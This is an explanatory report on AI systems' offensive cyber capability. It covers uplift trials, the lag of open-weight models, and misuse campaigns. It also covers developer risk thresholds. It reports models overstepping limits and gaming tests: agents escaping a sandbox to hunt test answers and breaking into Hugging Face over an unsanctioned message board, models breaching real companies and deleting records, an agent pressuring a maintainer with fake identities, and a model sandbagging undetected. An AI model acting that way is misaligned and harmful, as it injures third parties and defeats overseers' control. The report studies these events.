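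RAND changed both the models and how people used them between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. A student competition suggests that the switch from chatbot to agent accounts for much of the improvement. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants, most of them undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 new challenges. All 41 had an AI assistant, and 17 of them had never entered such a competition.

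Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Claude Code solved eight of the 17 with Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's participants had used as a chatbot. It solved 11 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company's proprietary agent solved 12 at a cost of $96 and would have come second among the human teams.

According to Tang and colleagues, the participants' prompts often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices gave the model too little context or repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. An agent avoids much of this because it collects its own context and decides its next step. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but it helps explain why a strong model may help a novice little when used only as a chatbot.

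Terminal benchmarks are a better indicator of what novices can do with AI than they used to be. They test an agent that receives a goal and carries out the work itself, which is probably how a novice would use Claude Code. They were much less informative about novices who had to copy a chatbot's suggestions into a terminal and work out what had gone wrong.

### Human testers with an agent

People can also add to what a capable agent does alone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to carry out a penetration test on a simulated network. They paired participants with similar penetration-testing experience, then randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers also had the same agent attempt the task once by itself.

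| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Average number of actions outside the permitted scope | 25.3 | 0.4 | 73 |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI access raised the share of people who reached the internal network from 15% to 65%, an uplift of 50 points (95% range roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing). RAND's trial had almost four times as many participants but found no clear effect on whole attacks, so the effect here was probably much larger. The tool here was an agent instead of a chatbot, and Yu and colleagues chose a model that would help with authorised testing without frequent refusals.

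The agent's solo score was a poor guide to the most important result. Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average person with AI but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It found 22 weaknesses there but kept working on a web application that led no further. One participant whose agent stalled on the same application told it to try another, which led inside. Another participant rejected their agent's view that it had run out of options, and the agent later broke through. A third accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

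A single run is weak evidence about the agent, since a system that breaks in half the time would still fail a single attempt half the time. The records of what people did are more convincing. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions, and in almost half of them the person was telling the agent what to do next. People apparently still helped by choosing a direction, even though the agent did most of the technical work.

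AI seems to have helped people get into the internal network more than it helped them once they were inside. Those who got in found weaknesses on about eight machines each, whether or not they had AI, although only three people without AI got that far. The highest individual score, 158, also went to someone without AI, compared with a maximum of 135 in the AI group.

The people with AI also strayed outside the permitted scope much more often. Fifteen did so at least once, compared with two without AI, though four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's violations. Scope limits don't apply to criminals, but careless scanning can still alert a defender, and the study didn't penalise participants for noise.

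NeuroGrid, a competition held in November 2025, provides a much larger comparison. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

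Lower-ranked teams showed the largest advantage in challenges solved, while elite teams showed the larger gain in speed, at 4.1 times faster compared with 1.4 times across all teams. This fits the idea that AI gives novices new abilities and mainly saves experts time. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the 27-point gap doesn't measure uplift. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, sells cybersecurity training and has a commercial interest in the results.

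### How far open-weight models trail

A model's cyber capability helps only people who can use the model. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, monitor accounts and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards and keep their copies. The delay before open-weight models reach a given level of cyber capability therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

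Researchers estimate that delay by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 isolated tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the cyber range result weaker evidence because it tested the models on few ranges.

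Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October with its Cyber ECI, which combines many security benchmarks. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, the model that built the Firefox exploits, and it scored as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

The two estimates overlap, so they don't conflict. Epoch AI tested a later model on a different mix of tasks, and much of its index measures exploit development, where closed models had recently made large gains. AISI also warns that its setup probably understates the capability of open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

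Open-weight models trail the frontier by less on general tests than they do at hacking, so general scores can make their hacking ability look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

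Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones, so it is poor value for someone who needs a complete attack. But on isolated tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

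### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two models from Moonshot AI show how quickly the best open-weight model can change. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
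|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any chosen code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). ExploitBench gives partial credit, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any exploit that let it run code of its choice. The comparison favours the American models in one respect, because the testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

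Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Kimi K3's first success came close behind the frontier, but it was much less reliable than the best closed models, which by then succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it on three new cyber ranges with Anthropic's model from June. The result implies that Moonshot's model came four months later, and its open weights five months later. AISI says the gap has "broadly held", but anyone can now download a model that is better at hacking than those previously available.

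The first of these ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company network with no active defenders. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine had antivirus software and that AISI had disabled weaker login methods. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These successes are too few to establish which model is better, and there could be a fairly large difference in either direction.

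Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure covers only the successful runs and failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life, where 3 of 10 runs succeeded (10 × $42 ÷ 3). This is still little compared with what an intruder could steal from a company. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests, although AISI had not removed any safeguards.

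Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, and this is the most informative result so far about terminal scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and well above GPT-6 Astra, yet both Astra models took over the range in every completed run. The simpler explanation is that the Astra models have some ability that Terminal-Bench doesn't measure, though a smaller token budget or a different starting position might explain some of the difference.

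### Restricted access to closed models

Developers can restrict closed models in ways they can't restrict an open model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations, partly to give defenders a head start. Martin reports that in December Anthropic also announced a block on all use of Claude for work on breaking encryption.

Restricting one model gives defenders little time if another developer soon releases a similar one. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

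Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, including any that had been using the models for defence. The following month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which gave anyone cut off by such an order an alternative for defence or attack.

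Kimi K3's weights are open, but most people would have to rent access to it from a hosting company, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. The hosting company could monitor its customers or refuse them. However, a customer could go to another host, and a well-funded group could run its own copy where nobody else can observe it.

People without access to the Astra models may soon have open-weight equivalents. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. The January to April estimate is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned in July that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the largest recent jumps.

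An open-weight model with roughly the skill needed to solve RAND's challenges was probably available to novices by June 2026, when RAND published its warning. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved the challenges, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's isolated tasks. However, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 on longer attacks, and nobody has published a trial of what novices can do with it.

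## Recorded attacks and intrusions during tests

Real attackers have used AI agents since at least 2025, and developers have published accounts of some of these operations. Models have also broken into real companies by mistake during security tests. Both kinds of incident involved live systems, but the records are much less complete than those from an experiment.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

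In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

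Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from studying networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, whether to use stolen login details and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. In the example, the operator's share of the time could be from about 1% to 14%. A few minutes of human judgement can also matter more than hours of scanning, as they did in Yu and colleagues' trial.

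The attackers' own software split each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and managed the move from one stage to the next. The campaign therefore doesn't show that Claude could have run a whole intrusion without such help. Most of the tools were freely available security programs, and much of the work was therefore ordinary terminal use.

Claude also made mistakes that an automatic check would have caught. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had made the same kind of error on the university network.

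Outsiders can't check most of this account, because Anthropic declined to name the targets or say what data the attackers may have taken, as CircleID reported. An analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, discusses security specialists' scepticism about the claims. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the account, since its report also recommends AI for defence. But the report describes findings that the model invented, which Anthropic would have had little reason to include if it only wanted to advertise the model.

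### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. None of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what some attackers achieved with AI but not what is typical.

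Public reporting links one espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents automatically revised it until it was no longer detected.

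This may be consistent with models' mediocre scores on Irregular's evasion tasks, though the two seem to conflict. An agent trying to get past a security product can clearly tell whether it succeeded and try again, much as in a benchmark task, but a security team watching a live network may stop an intruder after one failed attempt.

Anthropic also disrupted criminals it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one case, they used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Terminal-Bench would be a poor guide to this kind of attack because it leaves out many of the tools for managing cloud services.

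A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search around the clock for unknown vulnerabilities in security products. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company, so this is not a clear case of AI turning novices into experts.

A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw and broke into at least four websites with it. In a separate attack, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another case involving an unknown flaw. These cases suggest exceptions to the NCSC's finding that recent AI-assisted attacks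 involved no new weaknesses, though the NCSC may have been looking at different attacks.

### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic, Meta and Google have each confirmed that a model broke into real systems during a test involving Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told to recover a flag in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. CTV News reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's.

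| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and user data from a company, and deleted records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
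| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| A Meta model | Exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped |

These intrusions mostly required persistence and basic skills. In the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed, Claude exploited problems such as weak passwords and found no complex vulnerabilities. Gemini guessed login details or found them publicly available. The Straits Times also reports that Meta said its model had not carried out a sophisticated attack. The Claude runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, longer than many benchmarks allow.

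The internal research model needed only one poorly protected target among the thousands it scanned. It also didn't need to be especially stealthy, since neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. AI-driven attacks may be fairly easy to detect, as the NCSC says, but only for organisations that monitor for them.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, after it deliberately gave models internet access for a test. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. These were 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any run caused real-world harm, so the incident is better evidence of what models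 will attempt than of what they can achieve.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Models showed much more advanced skill in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards when they escaped their sandbox and went looking for the test's answers. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the intrusion, and Sol also took part. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

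During the incident, the models found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), this shows that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without access to the source code. The incident also combined stages that most benchmarks test separately: finding flaws, exploiting them and moving from one machine to others.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, though they sometimes got in each other's way and some refused to take part.

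This incident is better documented than most because the victim published its own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its models. Hugging Face had used its own AI tools to detect and analyse the intrusion, and had already concluded that an autonomous AI system carried out all of it. The agents therefore succeeded against a company with working defences, but they did not stay hidden for long.

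### Whether the scores gave warning

Some security scores suggested that models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Sol had scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, and AISI's tests on cyber ranges had shown that it could sustain long attacks. OpenAI concluded from the incident that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". OpenAI's account gives no overall benchmark score for the research model, so the evidence for that model is less direct.

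On ExploitGym, the test that led to the intrusion, Sol solved about a quarter of the tasks in two hours and a third in six. Those scores are for one agent with a fixed time limit. OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark, which means they had solved the other 700, or 78%, at least once, although some of those solutions may have involved cheating. The 78% figure is probably a better guide than Sol's scores to what hundreds of agents can do when they share what they find.

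The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve these tasks still broke into a real company while looking for the answers.

Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was a weaker warning sign. It showed that Sol was a capable agent, but not that Sol was much better than GPT-5.6 Luna at developing exploits.

Low scores on security tests could also give false reassurance. Opus 4.6 had almost no success at developing exploits unaided and finished neither of AISI's first two ranges, but an early version had already broken into real systems in January 2026. A model that can't develop a new exploit may still be able to use an exposed password.

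Meta's case may be another example. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Muse Spark could not complete a full attack scenario, and judged that it did not materially change the cyber threat. The model in Meta's incident was reportedly a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, though the AI Incident Database notes that Meta had not confirmed this. The later version may have been stronger, but the original could already gain initial access in some scenarios and had solved four of six hard or expert-level isolated tasks at least once. Those abilities may be enough to break into a poorly protected service.

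Capability scores measure what a model can do when told to attack, so they couldn't have predicted that models would attack real companies unprompted. Anthropic says its pre-release behavioural tests did not reveal misalignment this severe either. When Anthropic later recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions.

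A model's tendency to attack can therefore change greatly while its capability stays much the same, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to accidental intrusions. They are more relevant to deliberate misuse, because a human decides to attack.

### Gaps in the record

The published cases include only attacks that somebody detected. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not how they use other companies' models, and nobody can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Quiet attacks are also the least likely to appear in the record, which could make AI-driven attacks look noisier than they are, including to the NCSC.

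Even a developer with full records can miss an intrusion. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but this search left out the set of runs that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

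Developers might also exaggerate an incident to make a model look powerful, or play it down to avoid blame. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the 2026 disclosures were a publicity stunt. The damage to other companies makes that unlikely, but a developer's explanation may still be unreliable. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in September it said it had relied too much on Claude's own statements about what it believed, and that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the attack.

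Outside investigations help, but a developer may limit what they cover. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's timeline begins in May and includes attacks by agents on the company's internal systems until 19 July. Anthropic has promised to let METR interview staff and see transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

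Reports also rarely give enough data to calculate a success rate. The 2025 espionage campaign had about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed breaches, but Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of breaches or the number of attempts on each target. Reports occasionally include failures. For example, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success. Without a consistent count of such failures, nobody can compare attackers' results with a benchmark's resolution rate.

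The records also don't show what the attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison group. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters are established groups that might have broken into many of the same organisations anyway. The lone activist may have gained more from AI, but estimating how much would require knowing what that person could do unaided.

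## How developers and governments turn results into risk ratings

A developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before release, when there is no record of what attackers can do with it. Most large developers use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Staff test the model, compare the results with the description, and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

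### The companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' definitions, though companies sometimes revise them. The table summarizes those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Company and threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
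| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws in "many hardened real world critical systems" and build working exploits of every severity without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of whole attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new exploit chains, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
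| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

OpenAI's definitions describe technical feats that testers can ask a model to attempt. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, which also depends on who attacks, whom they target and how well the victims respond, so testing the model alone can't determine it. Anthropic's examples include avoiding detection. OpenAI's definitions don't mention this, so a model with mediocre scores on evasion tasks can still reach OpenAI's highest level.

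All of the definitions leave room for judgement, so two careful teams could rate the same results differently. The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means and have little consensus on what counts as good security practice.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. According to the Forum, it can lead to further testing, stronger safeguards, or limits on development or deployment. The company that wrote the threshold usually decides whether its model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on the safeguards, and the leaders decide.

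### Whether terminal benchmarks count

The Forum also lists the public benchmarks that its members cite in connection with cyber risk. Anthropic cites Cybench, CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI cites CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and Google DeepMind cites only SWE-bench Verified. No company on the list cites a terminal benchmark. But SWE-bench Verified consists of ordinary programming problems, so these three developers already treat a general coding score as relevant to cyber risk.

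A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The cyber rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws on four public benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench (a test of reverse engineering). It also draws on two internal benchmarks, as well as assessments by OpenAI's own experts and outside testing by Irregular. None of these is a terminal-use benchmark.

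Terminal skill still affected the rating indirectly, because it helped determine whether the agent completed an attack. OpenAI's experts ran Astra in Codex, the company's ordinary coding harness, with debuggers and other standard research tools. An agent that couldn't use a command line would have done badly.

Developers generally present terminal scores as evidence that a model is useful. OpenAI published Terminal-Bench results in its launch announcement for GPT-5.6. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has separate sections for coding and cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the cyber tests that inform the Critical rating from "additional informational assessments".

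OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, citing expert assessments and internal results that showed large advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity". It didn't name the coding tests or explain how much weight they had, so this is only a hint that a general coding score contributed to the decision.

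### From High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). "Treated as High" is a weaker claim than a finding that the model had demonstrated that level of ability. This classification allows OpenAI to apply the safeguards while the evidence is still incomplete.

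OpenAI used its internal CTF challenges and CVE-Bench to assess the High level. GPT-5.6 Sol also received a High rating. OpenAI's testing suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. By September the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench were saturated, and OpenAI retired both.

The table compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. It includes Irregular's results on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, which OpenAI published in the system card.

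| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 58.2% |
| SRE-Bench, solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, targets broken | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

Astra's odds of success were 2.3 times Sol's on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 3.5 times on FrontierCyber and 3.9 times on CyScenarioBench. The terminal benchmark showed a large improvement, but a smaller one than the two cyber benchmarks did. This comparison covers only two models, both from one company, so it can't show how well terminal scores would predict risk ratings in general.

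The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from two tests in which Astra attacked widely used products. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the products' source code and could use up to 64 sub-agents. In a browser, it found several unknown flaws and built a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

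These results show that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is less certain that it could do so in "many hardened" systems. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven elite challenges. OpenAI withheld the names of its two targets to protect their users, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were. The rating is therefore partly an extrapolation, but it is probably better to risk overrating the model than to wait for proof across dozens of critical systems.

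GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later AISI published its Zero Energy results, and AISI thinks they support the rating for both Astra models. That test mainly concerns the second half of OpenAI's definition, carrying out whole attacks from a high-level goal, while the browser and operating system tests concern the first half. Together, the tests support the rating more strongly than either kind would alone.

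### What a Critical rating changed

OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it had settled the model's risk rating. In August it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also restricted network access and strengthened protection of the model's weights, since anyone who stole them could use the model without the controls on OpenAI's own service.

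OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. A small group of testers received the most advanced cyber features first, and other defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour and applied stricter refusal rules to accounts it considered risky. On a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

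Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training new models for two weeks. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted the pause, not the Critical rating, and OpenAI says it covered only "certain frontier training". Some larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer.

A Critical rating therefore took OpenAI time and money to address and limited what most customers could do with the model, but OpenAI still released it. A rating's practical meaning depends on how well the safeguards work, which is separate from what the model can do.

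### Ruling out a danger

Testing every model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested Astra would be slow and expensive, so developers often start with easier tests to try to rule out a danger. Anyone who can break into a hardened company network should be able to solve a simple security puzzle, so a model that fails the puzzle probably can't break into the network. A model that solves it may or may not be dangerous and needs a harder test.

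Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The invented figures below show how a single test should change their estimate.

| Condition of the test | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, well run | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Useful, poorly run | 70% | 30% | 10% | 37% |
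| Saturated | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, a fail almost rules out the danger, while a pass leaves it uncertain. In the middle row, a small token budget or refusals make a capable model fail more often, so the estimated risk after a fail is five times as high as in the top row. A pass raises the estimate to 37%, since 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37.

In the bottom row, the test has become useless because almost every model passes. A pass doesn't raise the estimate, and the rare fail is as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. OpenAI had to retire its CTF set and CVE-Bench for this reason. Once new models pass all the easy tests, a developer can no longer use those tests to rule out the dangerous ability and has to look for direct evidence of it.

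On hard tests, by contrast, success is stronger evidence than failure. Astra's browser exploit proved that it could attack at least one such product, but a failure would have proved little, because the product might have had no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time allowed. A success can still be misleading, as in one ExploitBench task where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw in the same software, which it had memorized. OpenAI built its set of newer flaws because of this kind of problem.

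Using a low score to rule out a dangerous capability also assumes that the model was trying. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Neither finding shows that a model has hidden its cyber ability unprompted, but both make a low score less reassuring. They matter less for models already rated Critical, since better performance couldn't raise the rating.

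### Meta's case for a lower rating

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a good example of how a developer rules out a risk. Meta wanted to release the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and tested it for cyber risk because strong coding models might also be able to automate attacks. Meta's thresholds include the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

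Meta gave this model and three open-weight rivals ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 15 minutes per attempt, and counted any success.

| Model | Cybench | Practice machines taken over | Private exploit challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 12 |

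Meta concluded that its model was no more dangerous than models anyone could already download, rated it "moderate" and released it. The models' failures on the practice machines are the most useful evidence, because Meta told them which kinds of weakness were present and gave them the answer to any step they couldn't complete. A model that fails with that much help is unlikely to take over a protected company network by itself.

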